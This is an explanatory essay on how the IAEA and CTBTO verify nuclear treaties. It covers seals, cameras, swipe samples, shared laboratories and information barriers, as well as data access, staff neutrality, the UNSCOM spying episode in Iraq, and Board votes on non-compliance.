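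Electronic seals send light through a loop of optical fibre and record each time the loop opens. By mid-2025, the IAEA had installed its latest model at eight facilities in four countries. It has also installed laser curtains at five facilities. A curtain detects anyone who enters a storage area, so the agency doesn't have to seal every cask inside.

Between visits, cameras take pictures at intervals and digitally sign them, as the test-ban stations sign their data. Since a host could still stage the scene, inspectors check whether somebody has blocked the view or changed the lighting. Reviewing months of pictures of an unchanging pond is slow, so at seven Canadian facilities the agency now uses image-recognition software for part of the review.

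Many of these instruments send their data to Vienna or a regional office, so the IAEA can notice a fault without waiting for the next visit. The agency reported monitoring 159 facilities remotely in 2022. In Ukraine, where the war has restricted inspectors' access, unattended instruments have helped maintain continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record of where the material is and what has happened to it. The agency reports that its cameras, seals and radiation monitors were available more than 99.9 per cent of the time, but it calculates this from failures per use, which does not measure how well the equipment resists someone determined to cheat.

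The volume of work has changed little in recent years, except for satellite images:

| | 2022 (IAEA) | 2023 (IAEA) | 2025 (Xinhua) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections and other visits | 2,975 | 3,136 | nearly 3,000 |
| Seals checked | 25,600 | 26,000 | over 24,000 |
| Cameras | 1,414 | 1,376 | nearly 1,400 |
| Satellite images bought | 1,795 | 1,768 | over 2,800 |

The figures for 2025 come from a video that the agency showed at a conference in November 2026, as reported in Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The agency's annual safeguards statement for 2025 also gives nearly 3,000 visits, at more than 1,400 facilities and other locations, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad. That is an average of about two visits to each. The statement for 2024 listed just over 1,300 locations. IAEA Bulletin's *Safeguards*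 (2022) put the number of inspectors regularly in the field at only about 275, and the agency recorded 14,066 days in the field that year, or about 51 per inspector.

The agency's staff work out the routes by which a state could obtain weapon material and estimate how long each would take. A route of two years or less counts as near-term, and one of five years or more as long-term. Inspectors visit more often when a route is shorter or involves more dangerous material. Russian, American and Brazilian experts were among those who helped define the standard times used in these estimates, which makes it harder for their governments to call the method biased.

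### Dust on a cloth

Accountancy covers only material that a state has declared. To look for undeclared material, inspectors wipe cotton cloths over walls, floors and equipment and send them to a laboratory. Nuclear work sheds particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across, and cleaning rarely removes them all. The laboratory measures the isotopes in individual particles. If a state has declared that a plant enriches uranium to 5 per cent, but the dust contains particles enriched to 60 per cent, either the declaration is wrong or the particles came from elsewhere. Such samples helped the agency to challenge North Korea's first declaration in 1992.

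Uranium particles found at a plant can come from somewhere else. In 2003 IAEA inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium, which Iran had not declared, at Natanz in Iran. Iran said they had arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts from abroad. In 2005 Pakistan, where the parts came from, sent the agency some of its own centrifuge parts for comparison, and the results largely supported Iran's explanation. The laboratories had identified the particles correctly, but the agency needed Pakistan's help to trace the source of most of them.

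Knowing when a particle was made would help show where it came from. Uranium slowly decays into other elements, and purifying it removes them, so the amount that has built up shows when the uranium was last purified. A particle older than the building was probably carried in. A single particle contains only minute amounts of these elements, and the agency's laboratory and its partners are still developing the method.

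### More than one laboratory

A state that distrusts the inspectors can just as easily distrust the laboratory that analyses their samples. The IAEA has its own laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, and also uses 26 others in 13 countries and at the European Commission, including Chinese, Russian and American ones. When these laboratories agree on a result, it is harder to dismiss, as it is when overlapping seismic records agree.

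The agency handles the samples so that laboratories can check one another:

- They take several swipes at one place, so that more than one laboratory can test them and some can stay in storage in case of a dispute.
- When they sample uranium or plutonium at a plant, the operator can keep a duplicate and measure it independently. This protects the host from a false accusation and the agency from a claim that it mixed up the bottles.
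- The agency replaces the names on swipe samples with codes, so that the analysts do not know which country they are testing. It also mixes in blind samples, whose contents it knows and the laboratory does not.

The codes matter most when a laboratory's country has a stake in the result. An analyst who wanted to help an ally or harm a rival would have to guess which cloth to lie about, and a lie about a blind sample would be obvious. The agency also regularly sends the same materials to all its laboratories and compares their results.

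Dividing samples does not help if somebody tampers with all of them before they leave the plant. One answer is to measure on site. The International Atomic Energy Agency runs a laboratory with Japan at Rokkasho and has portable equipment that measures enrichment at the plant, which also avoids shipping delays. When gas samples do have to travel, inspectors can trap uranium hexafluoride, a corrosive gas, in small solid pellets. The joint inspection agency of Argentina and Brazil developed this method, and inspectors have used it in three countries. The two governments set up the joint agency in 1991, after years of secret nuclear work on both sides, and inspectors from each country check the other's plants.

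### Whose instrument is it?

The agency buys some of its equipment, but member states develop or supply much of it. The United States provided a system that weighs uranium cylinders and measures their enrichment without an inspector present. Germany supported the software for a handheld radiation detector. National authorities have also provided cameras for joint use, so the agency and the authority take data from the same device and the plant does not have to make room for two.

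Joint use addresses the host's fear well, because the host's own authority knows exactly what the camera records. It is riskier for the inspector, because whoever supplied the device may know how to fool it. The agency therefore has to examine joint equipment before authorising its use, and needs a way to authenticate its own copy of the data. Its closest partner in this work is the European Commission, which runs its own nuclear inspections in the European Union and has no dispute with the agency. Their arrangement is therefore better evidence that joint equipment saves money than that two hostile governments would trust it.

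### Devices that only answer yes or no

The hardest case is a secret object that a state wants to prove it has. After the Cold War, the United States and Russia had plutonium from dismantled weapons, some of it still in the shape of weapon parts. In September 1996 they and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative to work out how inspectors could verify this material. An ordinary instrument that recorded the plutonium's gamma rays and neutrons could reveal a weapon part's composition and mass, which both governments keep secret. The NPT also forbids them to help other countries obtain nuclear weapons, and the agency's inspectors come from all over the world.

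Their solution was an information barrier, a device that measures something secret but shows only the answers to agreed questions. The detectors and a computer sit inside a closed cabinet. The host puts a sealed container in, the computer compares the readings with agreed limits, and lamps on the outside turn green or red. The lamps show whether the container holds plutonium, whether the plutonium is weapon-grade (no more than about one part of plutonium-240 to ten of plutonium-239), and whether there is more of it than an agreed minimum. In August 2000 American scientists at Los Alamos showed a Russian delegation a device like this measuring a real weapon component.

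Almost every precaution that reassures the host makes it harder for the inspector to check the instrument. The host wants the instrument to store no data and have no outside connection, and it wants no foreigner to touch the cabinet once its own security staff have approved it. The inspector would normally confirm that an instrument works by examining and copying its raw readings and taking it apart. Under the host's precautions, the inspector sees only a green lamp, which the host could easily fake by wiring it to a battery.

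Testing the device on known samples helps. If it shows green for unclassified plutonium and red for another metal, it isn't fixed on green. But the host could still build in a hidden switch and use it only when the real container is measured.

Random selection is a better defence. If the host builds ten identical devices, the inspector can pick one at random for the measurement and another to take away and dismantle. The host's best strategy is then to rig five, which gives a 28 per cent chance that the inspector measures with a rigged device and dismantles an unrigged one. If the inspector dismantles five instead, the host does best to rig only one, and its chance of cheating undetected drops to 10 per cent. This assumes that the inspector would recognise a rigged device on opening it, which is why designers prefer old, simple chips with no spare capacity to hide anything in. The device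 used for the measurement has to stay with the host because it may still hold secrets.

Britain and Norway worked on this problem together from 2007. In a 2009 exercise, Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played a country dismantling one, and Britain played the inspectors. They used radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium so that nobody could reveal a real secret. Their scientists also built an information barrier together, so each side could examine the design from the start instead of having to approve a finished device from the other. However, the two countries are NATO allies, and neither had a reason to cheat.

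Even if the device works perfectly, a green lamp shows only that a container holds enough plutonium of the right kind. A state could put in plutonium that had never been in a weapon and keep the weapon. Comparing each object with the recorded radiation pattern of a genuine warhead would be a stricter test, if the inspector could be sure that the recorded warhead was genuine. One way to be sure is to follow a warhead under seals and cameras from its missile to the dismantling room, but that brings the inspector much closer to military sites that the host wants to keep closed.

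The Trilateral Initiative ended in 2002. By then it had prototype equipment and a model inspection agreement, but neither the United States nor Russia signed one.

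## Deciding who sees the data

An information barrier shows everyone in the room its result but hides the measurements. The two nuclear bodies in Vienna handle data differently, in nearly opposite ways. The CTBTO sends every member state the raw recordings from its stations as well as its own analysis. The IAEA keeps most of what its inspectors learn confidential and reports its conclusions to its Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states. These arrangements determine who can check a disputed finding.

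### From the stations to the capitals

In 2025 the CTBTO's communications network carried an average of 36 gigabytes of data and analysis a day, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Few governments could do much with raw recordings alone, so the International Data Centre also sends out its own results in stages:

| Product | Timing | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Event List 1 | 1 hour | Events that a computer finds in data from primary seismic and hydroacoustic stations |
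| Standard Event List 2 | 4 hours | Adds auxiliary seismic and infrasound data |
| Standard Event List 3 | 6 hours | Adds data that arrived late |
| Reviewed Event Bulletin | Target of 10 days, or 2 once the treaty is in force | Events that analysts have checked |
| Standard Screened Event Bulletin | After the reviewed bulletin | Leaves out events that look natural |

To make the first three lists, a program looks for signals at each station and works out which signals at different stations came from the same event. Matching them is hard because there are typically more than 100 earthquakes a day. The program sometimes merges two events, splits one in two or lists an event that never happened. Analysts therefore check every entry in the third list and search for events the program missed.

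According to CTBTO's *Waveform data processing and analysis*, about half of events survive this review. In *25 Years of Seismic, Hydroacoustic, and Infrasound Data Analysis at the CTBTO*, Qorbani, Wang and colleagues give totals that imply a somewhat higher share. Between June 1999 and May 2023, the computer listed 1.27 million events and the reviewed bulletins contained 760,000, including some that analysts had added.

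The CTBTO publicly promises the centre's reviewed bulletin within two days, but that target applies only after the treaty enters into force. Until then, the target is ten days, according to *Advances in Operational Processing at the International Data Centre* (Mialle, Brown and Arora, 2019). In 2008 the review took four to six days, according to the CTBTO's *Data Processing at the International Data Centre*. The number of events has since grown much faster than the number of analysts. Qorbani and colleagues, who work at the centre, estimate that at least a fifth of the work exceeds what the staff can handle, so the staff often need two outside helpers.

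In a crisis, governments can get data within hours instead of waiting ten days. When North Korea tested a bomb on 25 May 2009, the first data went out at 02:24 GMT, about an hour and a half after the explosion (CTBTO, *Analysis Of The Announced DPRK Nuclear Test*, 2009). Staff updated the figures within two hours and again within four, and briefed member states the same morning.

Member states also have a say in the software. In 2025 their technical committee approved the machine-learning program NET-VISA as the new starting point for the analysts' review, after its experts examined the plan. The United States donated a new interface for the analysts, and 25 national data centres tested it. A government that still distrusts American code can run its own programs on the raw data.

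### National data centres

Each member state decides who receives its data by nominating authorised users through diplomatic channels. Its national data centre may be an earthquake institute or a radiation agency. The treaty gives these centres several ways to work independently of the analysts in Vienna. A state can ask the International Data Centre to apply its screening criteria to the bulletins, or install its own algorithms on the centre's computers. It can also ask for expert help in identifying the source of a particular event. The result counts as the requesting state's product, but every other party can see it, so no government can get a private analysis from the shared staff.

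The right to see the data is of little use to a country with nobody trained to read them. The CTBTO supplies free software and training, and since 2022 a campaign has helped 17 states to set up or revive a national data centre. Somalia and Latvia joined them in 2025. A country with one newly trained seismologist will probably still accept the CTBTO's bulletin without checking it, or ask an ally. Equal access still matters to that country, because its ally's rivals have the same recordings and can point out the ally's mistakes.

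Scientists outside government have much less access. Member states disagreed for years about whether anyone should use the data for other purposes, until the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami helped persuade them to allow it, according to NTI's *Nuclear Testing*. By the end of 2025, 22 states had agreements to use the data for tsunami warnings. Researchers can apply for free access for approved projects, but the CTBTO counted only 60 such users in 13 countries. Most academic seismologists rely instead on other networks, whose recordings anyone can download.

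### Who decides what an event was

The treaty's Protocol, in CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022), requires the centre's products to be "without prejudice to final judgements with regard to the nature of any event" and leaves those judgements to the member states. The centre reports an event's time, location, depth and size, with the uncertainty of each figure, but it doesn't declare that a country has tested a bomb.

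Screening comes closest to a judgement. A program compares the sizes of different seismic waves, because earthquakes typically produce weak P-waves, which arrive first, and strong S-waves, while explosions usually do the reverse. It also takes the event's depth into account. According to Villagrán, Mialle and Graham, the program screens out 32 per cent of reviewed events as natural or otherwise non-nuclear. It does not consider another 35 per cent because they are below magnitude 3.5, and has too little data on 19 per cent. The remaining 14 per cent are tested but not screened out. At the average rate since 1999, that is more than 4,000 events a year, so not being screened out does not amount to an accusation.

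This division of labour protects the centre. Suppose it had to rule on whether the invented state of Borovia had tested a bomb. Borovia, which hosts some of the centre's stations and pays part of its budget, could punish it for the answer, and Borovia's rivals would have a reason to press the analysts for the verdict they wanted. Because the centre leaves that judgement to governments, Borovia can dispute a depth or a magnitude with its own calculations, but it can't complain that the centre has found it guilty. If a government raises a false alarm, it damages its own reputation rather than the centre's.

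The rule also has a drawback, because a government that privately has no doubt can keep calling the evidence inconclusive, and no common authority will contradict it. This frustrates the public. After North Korea's first test in 2006, governments and journalists kept asking the staff whether the explosion was nuclear. CTBTO's *Tremendous progress in the build-up of the CTBT's verification regime*, a fact sheet from 2009, stated that xenon found in Canada came from the North Korean explosion. That went beyond reporting measurements, but it carried little risk, since North Korea had announced the test itself and was not a member. Making such a statement about a member that denied testing would be much riskier, as the staff's handling of a disputed event in June 2020 illustrates.

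### The Kara Sea, August 1997

On 16 August 1997 stations in several countries recorded a small tremor near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic island where the Soviet Union had held its last nuclear test in 1990. Russia had signed the test-ban treaty eleven months earlier. CIA analysts at first told senior officials that the tremor was a nuclear explosion, according to the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL. The story reached the press, and spokesmen for the State and Defense Departments said the event had "explosive characteristics". Russia said it was a tremor under the Kara Sea and demanded an apology.

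Russia was right about where the tremor happened, but its denial alone would have convinced few people in Washington. American university seismologists could check the location themselves using recordings from nearby stations whose data were open to all, as the Los Angeles Times' *Fallout From a Nuclear Nonevent* describes. P-waves travel faster than S-waves, so the gap between their arrivals grows with distance. By comparing this gap with those from past nuclear tests, the seismologists placed the tremor under the sea, about 100 kilometres or more from the test site.

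Richards and Kim (1997), seismologists at Columbia University, wrote that this location was established within days and left an earthquake as the only possibility. Experts in the United States, Britain, Norway and Canada reached the same conclusion, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). American officials were still calling the event unresolved in late September.

In November the CIA published the conclusions of an outside panel, which found that the event was "almost certainly" unconnected with the test site and was not nuclear. The panel would not say whether it was an earthquake or some other explosion. It agreed with the agency that Russia had been carrying out weapons-related experiments on Novaya Zemlya that same month, so the suspicion had some basis. The government may have been slower to accept the seismic evidence because of its own intelligence. Ruling out a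 nuclear explosion took more than two months, according to Arms Control Today's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997).

Open data let Americans clear Russia of an American charge, which is about the best a rival can hope for from shared monitoring. The data did not make the American government admit its mistake quickly. The episode also shows why it helps to have states judge events rather than the CTBTO's staff. If the staff had made the same mistake, Russia would have had good reason to distrust them afterwards.

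### North Korea, May 2010

In May 2010, four stations in South Korea, Japan and Russia detected radioactive xenon and its decay products in air that had recently passed over North Korea. De Geer, of the Swedish Defence Research Agency, argued in *Radionuclide Evidence for Low-Yield Nuclear Testing in North Korea in April/May 2010* (2012) that the readings were consistent with a small test on 11 May. The Arms Control Association pointed out in *Study Alleges DPRK N-Tests in 2010; Findings Questioned* that no seismic station or network had detected such an explosion.

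Columbia seismologists Schaff, Kim and Richards (2012) looked for the missing signal in *Seismological Constraints on Proposed Low-Yield Nuclear Testing*. They searched records from a station in northeastern China for the five days on which De Geer's scenarios put an explosion. They used cross-correlation, in which a computer slides the recording of a known event along a new record and looks for a match. Waves from the same place take the same path and so make a similar pattern, which the computer can find even when noise hides it from the eye. They found no sign of an explosion. Richards told State of the Planet (2012), Columbia's news site, that a false alarm could be serious and that "you could start a war".

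Chinese seismologists then found a tiny tremor on 12 May that the Columbia group had missed. One of them, Wen Lianxing, called it a nuclear test equal to 2.9 tonnes of TNT, plus or minus 0.8, according to The Korea Herald. That is less than a hundredth of the treaty network's 500-tonne detection threshold. For a while the tremor and the xenon appeared to support each other. A later analysis in a seismological journal concluded that the tremor was probably an earthquake, according to the news report *North Korean seismic event of May 2010 likely was earthquake*.

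The earthquake accounts for the tremor but not for the xenon. The National Interest's *Did North Korea Conduct a Secret Nuclear Test in 2010?* argues that the evidence is a set of coincidences that someone could assemble for almost any day. That may well be right, since xenon also has sources other than nuclear tests. But this explanation is harder to test than the claim about the tremor, because few stations measure xenon and governments control most of the data.

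Swedish, American and Chinese scientists argued about a possible test without the CTBTO having to take a side. They corrected one another in public and sometimes contradicted their own earlier results. They still took more than six years to settle the seismic part of the question. Shared data make a false claim easier to expose, but a government may have only days to decide how to respond to a suspected test.

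### What the IAEA keeps to itself

The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement forbids the agency from publishing what it learns in a country or sharing it with another state. The agency may give specific information to its Board and to staff who need it for their work, but only as far as the agency's job requires. Publishing even a summary of the nuclear material under safeguards requires a Board decision and the consent of the states concerned. The agency gives the inspected state the results of its inspections and gives the public a yearly statement of general conclusions. Reports on disputed cases such as Iran go to member governments, and journalists often obtain copies, but the measurements behind them stay inside the agency.

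There are good reasons for this. A plant's operator may be competing with companies in an inspector's home country, and the layout of an enrichment plant could help a third country build one. An exact account of where a state keeps its plutonium would help thieves or an air force planning an attack. Iran has claimed that the agency's reporting helped its attackers. Most of all, a government that expected its rivals to read everything the inspectors wrote would show the inspectors as little as the agreement allowed.

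Confidentiality becomes a problem when a government rejects a finding. In a 2025 report, IAEA staff repeated that there were discrepancies in Iran's nuclear accounts and that Iran had not explained them credibly. Iran's president accused the agency of "presenting false reports". RUSI's *Implications of Strikes on Iran’s Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility* rejects the charge on the grounds that the concerns go back years, under several directors general, and came from technical staff. That argument is reasonable, but it relies on the agency's record. An outside expert who wanted to check the discrepancies themselves would need the weighings and sample results, which the agency cannot hand over.

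Iraq shows what can happen when others doubt that record. In March 2003 the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. He was right, but the agency had missed much of Iraq's earlier programme, which had damaged its standing in Washington. According to RUSI, this was one of the things that made it easier to misuse American intelligence to justify the invasion. Publishing the inspection records would probably not have stopped the war, since American leaders had other reasons for it and no record can cover places that inspectors never visited. Still, American nuclear engineers had no access to the inspectors' measurements comparable to the access to data that had let American seismologists contradict their own government in 1997.

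### The price of a revealing instrument

The difference comes more from what each body's instruments pick up than from how open the body wants to be. A seismometer thousands of kilometres from a test site records the explosion along with many earthquakes, which states have no need to hide. A camera inside a plant shows whether anyone has moved the uranium, but it also shows how the plant works. The more sensitive information an instrument reveals beyond what it is there to check, the less widely its data can be shared.

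| Instrument | Agreed question | What else the data can reveal | Who can have the raw data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic station | Was there an explosion, and where? | Earthquakes and mine blasts | All CTBTO members and approved researchers |
| Radionuclide station | Was it nuclear? | Releases from reactors and hospitals, and accidents | All CTBTO members and approved researchers |
| Camera in a nuclear plant | Has anyone moved the material? | Layout, equipment and working methods | The IAEA, and sometimes the national authority |
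| Swipe sample from a plant | Does the plant do only what the state declared? | Other nuclear work in the building | The IAEA and its laboratories |
| Detector behind an information barrier | Does the container hold enough weapon-grade plutonium? | The design of a weapon | Nobody |

The radionuclide stations are a borderline case. Their data go to as many governments as seismic data do, but can expose secrets that have nothing to do with a nuclear test. The stations that stopped reporting after the accident at Nyonoksa were radionuclide stations.

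Even under the test-ban treaty, monitoring becomes more secretive as the instruments move closer. The organisation must protect confidential information about civil and military facilities that it obtains during verification, and a state may shield sensitive installations unrelated to the treaty. These rules rarely affect seismic data from distant stations, but they would immediately affect an inspection team on a military base. If the CTBTO carried out on-site inspections, it would therefore face some of the IAEA's difficulties.

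A designer who cannot place the instruments far away can make them less revealing or show their data to fewer people. An information barrier is the extreme form of the first approach, and nobody can repeat the analysis afterwards. Restricting access preserves the readings for a few people to recheck, but everyone else has to trust them.

The inspected state can let more people see the data, because the agency's confidentiality rules do not stop a government from publishing its own records. A state that disputes a finding could release its accounts and its measurements of the duplicate samples. It would also choose which ones to release, and the agency could not freely publish the rest to correct any misleading impression.

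## Keeping staff and governing boards neutral

When outsiders cannot check the measurements, they have to trust the people who took them. The IAEA and the CTBTO try to earn that trust with rules about whom they hire, whose orders the staff follow and who votes on the results. Most of these rules leave the organisation with less expertise. A United Nations commission that inspected Iraq in the 1990s lacked several of them, and its history illustrates their purpose.

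### Rules for the staff

The IAEA's Statute bars the director general and staff from seeking or receiving instructions from anyone outside the agency, and member states promise not to try to influence them. CTBTO's *Staff Regulations and Rules* (2023) impose almost the same ban. Staff members may keep their "national sentiments", but they need permission from the organisation's head to speak to the press or publish an article about its work. Nobody can stop an analyst from taking a call from her old ministry, so the ban depends on her honesty and on colleagues noticing if she biases her results.

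Colleagues from other countries are more likely to notice national bias. About 300 people from more than 90 countries work at the CTBTO's headquarters. The organisation appoints only nationals of states that have signed the treaty, which rules out Indians, Pakistanis and North Koreans. That is a fair incentive to sign, but the treaty cannot take effect until those three countries ratify it, and their governments have no citizens who know the organisation from the inside. The IAEA's Statute puts competence and integrity first in hiring. The agency must then consider recruiting widely across countries and how much each member contributes, so the biggest contributors have some claim to posts.

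All CTBTO staff have fixed-term contracts of at most three years, with no right to renewal, and total service is limited to seven years, according to a CTBTO vacancy notice. This turnover stops one country's nationals from holding a key post for decades. It also forces out analysts just as they have become good at the work, and the same notice stresses succession planning to keep expertise. Short terms may even weaken independence, because someone who will soon need a job at a government institute back home has a reason not to offend that government.

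Member states also lend the CTBTO "cost-free experts" and junior officers. They are attractive because the organization's budget traditionally rises only with inflation (Mayhew and Höfter, 2024, *Navigating the CTBTO*). But the staff rules let seconded experts stay in their own country's pension scheme. Consultants are not staff, so the ban on government instructions covers them only if their contracts include it.

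States compete hardest over the top job. The IAEA's Board appoints the director general for four years, and the Statute sets no limit on reappointment. The test-ban treaty will limit the head of its organisation to two terms once it enters into force. In 2020 Lassina Zerbo, near the end of his second term, said he would be available for a third if member states wished, according to The Strategist's *Choosing the next overseer of the nuclear-test-ban treaty*. Robert Floyd beat him the following year in an election that Giovannini (2021) calls "protracted and combative" in *The CTBT at 25 and Beyond*.

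### Refusing an inspector

A government must approve each IAEA inspector before that person can work in its country. Governments already had this right under the agency's early inspection rules. Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, the director general sends the government each candidate's name, qualifications, nationality and grade, and the government has 30 days to answer. If it refuses, or withdraws its consent at any later time, the agency must propose someone else. If repeated refusals would impede inspections, the director general can take the matter to the IAEA's Board of Governors.

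A state's right to reject individual inspectors makes inspections easier to accept, because a government that can turn away one suspected spy has less reason to turn away everyone. But it can also turn away the inspectors who know its plants best. In September 2023, after the United States, Britain, France and Germany had criticised Iran at a meeting of the International Atomic Energy Agency's Board, Iran withdrew its consent for several inspectors. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said Iran had removed about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors there, including enrichment experts, though he acknowledged that the agreement allowed it. The agency could send other qualified people, but they would not have years of experience with those plants.

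The test-ban treaty deals with this better, at least on paper. Governments may object to individuals on the list of possible inspectors, but once told of an inspection, they can't ask for anyone on the team to be removed. A government can therefore still keep out someone it distrusts, but it must object before it knows which inspection it will want to weaken. Nobody from the accusing or accused state may serve on the team.

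### The commission in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. It set up the UN Special Commission, or UNSCOM, to find and destroy them, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. The Council imposed these inspections on a defeated country, so Iraq had no right to refuse particular inspectors.

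UNSCOM had few employees of its own. Governments lent it most of its experts and kept paying them, largely because people who know how to find a missile factory or a germ-weapon laboratory tend to work for governments. More than 40 countries helped, according to RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999). The United States, which supplied much of the expertise and equipment, also wanted Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein, removed from power.

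The inspectors destroyed large stocks of chemical weapons and missiles, but Iraq hid documents and equipment and moved them ahead of inspections. Some of the units that did this also protected Saddam. To find out what they were hiding, UNSCOM began listening to their radios. Press reports in early 1999, mostly from unnamed officials, described three operations:

- In 1996 and 1997 inspectors carried commercial receivers that recorded coded Iraqi radio traffic. They delivered the recordings by hand to analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States, according to Lippman and Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM*.
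- In 1998 an American device took over. A spy posing as an inspector left it in Iraq, and it worked for ten months with the knowledge of only a few people in UNSCOM, The Tribune reported. It sent its recordings by satellite to the US National Security Agency, which passed some of them back to UNSCOM, according to a Wall Street Journal report retold in The Irish Times' *UN must 'act firmly' on US spy charges*.
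- From 1996 American intelligence also hid eavesdropping equipment in the system that carried pictures from UNSCOM's cameras at distant sites. The American technicians who installed and maintained it were intelligence operatives, according to CBS News. They listened to the Iraqi military, and UNSCOM neither knew nor benefited, as Gellman (1999) reported in the Washington Post from government employees and classified documents.

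Richard Butler, UNSCOM's head, denied that his team had helped anyone spy. The office of Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, rejected a report that he was convinced of the charges (United Nations, *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM*, 1999). American officials admitted receiving intelligence from the inspectors but called it a by-product of the search for weapons (Lippman and Goshko, *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*, 1999). They also confirmed that they had installed equipment to intercept coded radio messages, and said that UNSCOM had asked for it (Arms Control Association, *UNSCOM Said to Aid U.S. Spying*). Scott Ritter, an American former inspector, went further and claimed that an inspection team with nine CIA officials in it might have orchestrated a coup attempt in June 1996, but he did not offer proof of all his claims.

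The bugged camera system was the worst abuse, because Iraq had accepted it for one purpose and it was secretly serving another. But the operations that UNSCOM itself approved would have been damaging enough. A recording of Saddam's guards could reveal both where they were hiding a missile file and where he would spend the night. UNSCOM needed help to decode the traffic, so it had to give the recordings to governments that were interested in both. According to the reports, the information helped the United States choose targets when it bombed Iraq in December 1998.

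UNSCOM had already lost access to Iraq when the spying scandal broke, so the scandal did not cause the loss. Iraq briefly expelled the American inspectors in late 1997, complaining of spies. It stopped cooperating with inspections in August 1998 and with monitoring at the end of October. On 16 December UNSCOM withdrew its staff, hours before American and British bombing began, and they never went back. The first spying reports appeared three weeks later. Iraq had been hiding things from the inspectors since 1991, well before the reported eavesdropping, so better staffing rules would not have made it honest. But the reports made it far harder for UNSCOM's supporters to argue for its return, because one of Iraq's complaints now looked justified. UN weapons inspectors stayed out of the country for almost four years, so nobody on the ground could show whether its weapons programmes had stopped.

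### What the successor changed

In 1999 a UN panel recommended using UN employees wherever possible instead of experts on loan, and using monitoring only to carry out Security Council resolutions, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. That December the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Its staff were to be international civil servants from as many countries as possible, trained in Iraqi culture as well as in weapons. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, ran UNMOVIC. He accepted tips from intelligence services but gave them no information in return.

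The new rules left fewer candidates for inspector. A missile engineer at a national laboratory could no longer spend three months in Baghdad on her usual salary, and had to resign or take leave to join the UN. Blix partly made up for this by training a roster of inspectors he could call on.

Iraq admitted UNMOVIC in November 2002 and generally gave it prompt access until the inspectors withdrew the following March, just before the American-led invasion. Iraq's cooperation is weak evidence that the reforms won its trust, because an army was gathering on its borders. The reforms mattered more to the members of the Security Council, who had to decide whether to believe Blix's reports. France and Russia relied on those reports when they argued against war. The United States had voted for his commission and supplied it with intelligence, but it still went to war.

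### Tips from interested governments

Inspectors still need intelligence, because a few hundred people can't search whole countries and governments don't declare their secret plants. The IAEA's Statute encourages members to provide any information they judge helpful. The article containing this provision is mostly about exchanging scientific knowledge, but it doesn't exclude satellite photographs or stolen documents.

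An agency can use such information safely if it treats it as a reason to inspect. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in Syria. The following April the United States gave the IAEA photographs and said that the building had been a secret reactor. ElBaradei, who still headed the agency, complained that nobody had told it before the bombing, when inspectors could have seen the building intact. Inspectors went in June and took swipe samples, and laboratories found particles of processed uranium that Syria had never declared. Syria said the particles came from the Israeli missiles. The agency thought this unlikely, and in 2011 it concluded that the building was very probably a reactor. Inspectors had used the American photographs to decide where to look, but they collected the uranium evidence themselves.

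Inspectors can also test documents. Before the invasion of Iraq, the United States gave the IAEA letters that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. The agency's staff compared them with genuine papers from Niger's government and found names, dates and signatures that could not be right. ElBaradei told the Security Council in March 2003 that the letters were not authentic. Blix said later that inspectors had found anything at all at only three of the sites that intelligence services had suggested, and no weapons of mass destruction at any of them.

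Checking each tip does not remove all the bias. Governments pass on information about their enemies and keep quiet about their friends, so an agency that receives only accurate tips may still spend its time on one side's adversaries. The accused state often can't see the evidence, because the government that supplied it wants to protect its source. Russia raised similar objections when the IAEA began planning inspections around everything it knew about a state, not only the material the state had declared. In 2014 the IAEA gave its Board a long supplementary report to answer members' questions about the plan.

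An agency could reduce the problem by recording which government supplied each tip and how often its earlier tips had proved right. It could also refuse to open a formal case until its own instruments had found something. But a state could then avoid a case by keeping inspectors away from the building that held the evidence.

### When a board votes on a measurement

The CTBTO's data centre leaves judgements about an event to governments. The IAEA does judge whether states comply with their safeguards agreements, but it separates that decision from inspection. Inspectors report any breach to the director general, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board decides whether the state has failed to comply. If so, the Statute requires the Board to inform the UN Security Council.

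The Board can find a state in non-compliance by a simple majority of those voting, although it needs a two-thirds majority to set the agency's budget. In June 2011 it found Syria in non-compliance with only 17 of its 35 members in favour. Six members, including Russia and China, voted against and eleven abstained, although all 35 had the same evidence of uranium particles.

Governments have also not defined what they are voting on. Alvira (2026) points out in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* that the term "non-compliance" appears in neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the safeguards agreements, and the Board has never tried to agree on a definition. This lets it deal with unusual cases, but the public can easily take a finding as proof of a bomb programme. Under the standard agreement, the Board can act even if the agency simply cannot verify that nobody has diverted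 nuclear material. The Board must first give the state every reasonable chance to reassure it. The state can take most disputes about the agreement to arbitration, but not a dispute over this finding.

A vote can therefore damage trust in measurements that nobody has shown to be wrong. Staff reports and Board resolutions both reach the public as the work of "the IAEA". In June 2025 the Board passed a resolution, introduced by the United States, Britain, France and Germany, that found Iran in non-compliance. The resolution drew on a staff report that the Board had requested in an earlier resolution, but the report itself did not declare Iran non-compliant. RUSI's analyst Darya Dolzikova, who defends the report, concedes that Iran's complaint that the Board is political may have some merit. A reader in Tehran has little reason to distinguish the report from the resolution, particularly as Israel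 attacked the day after the vote.

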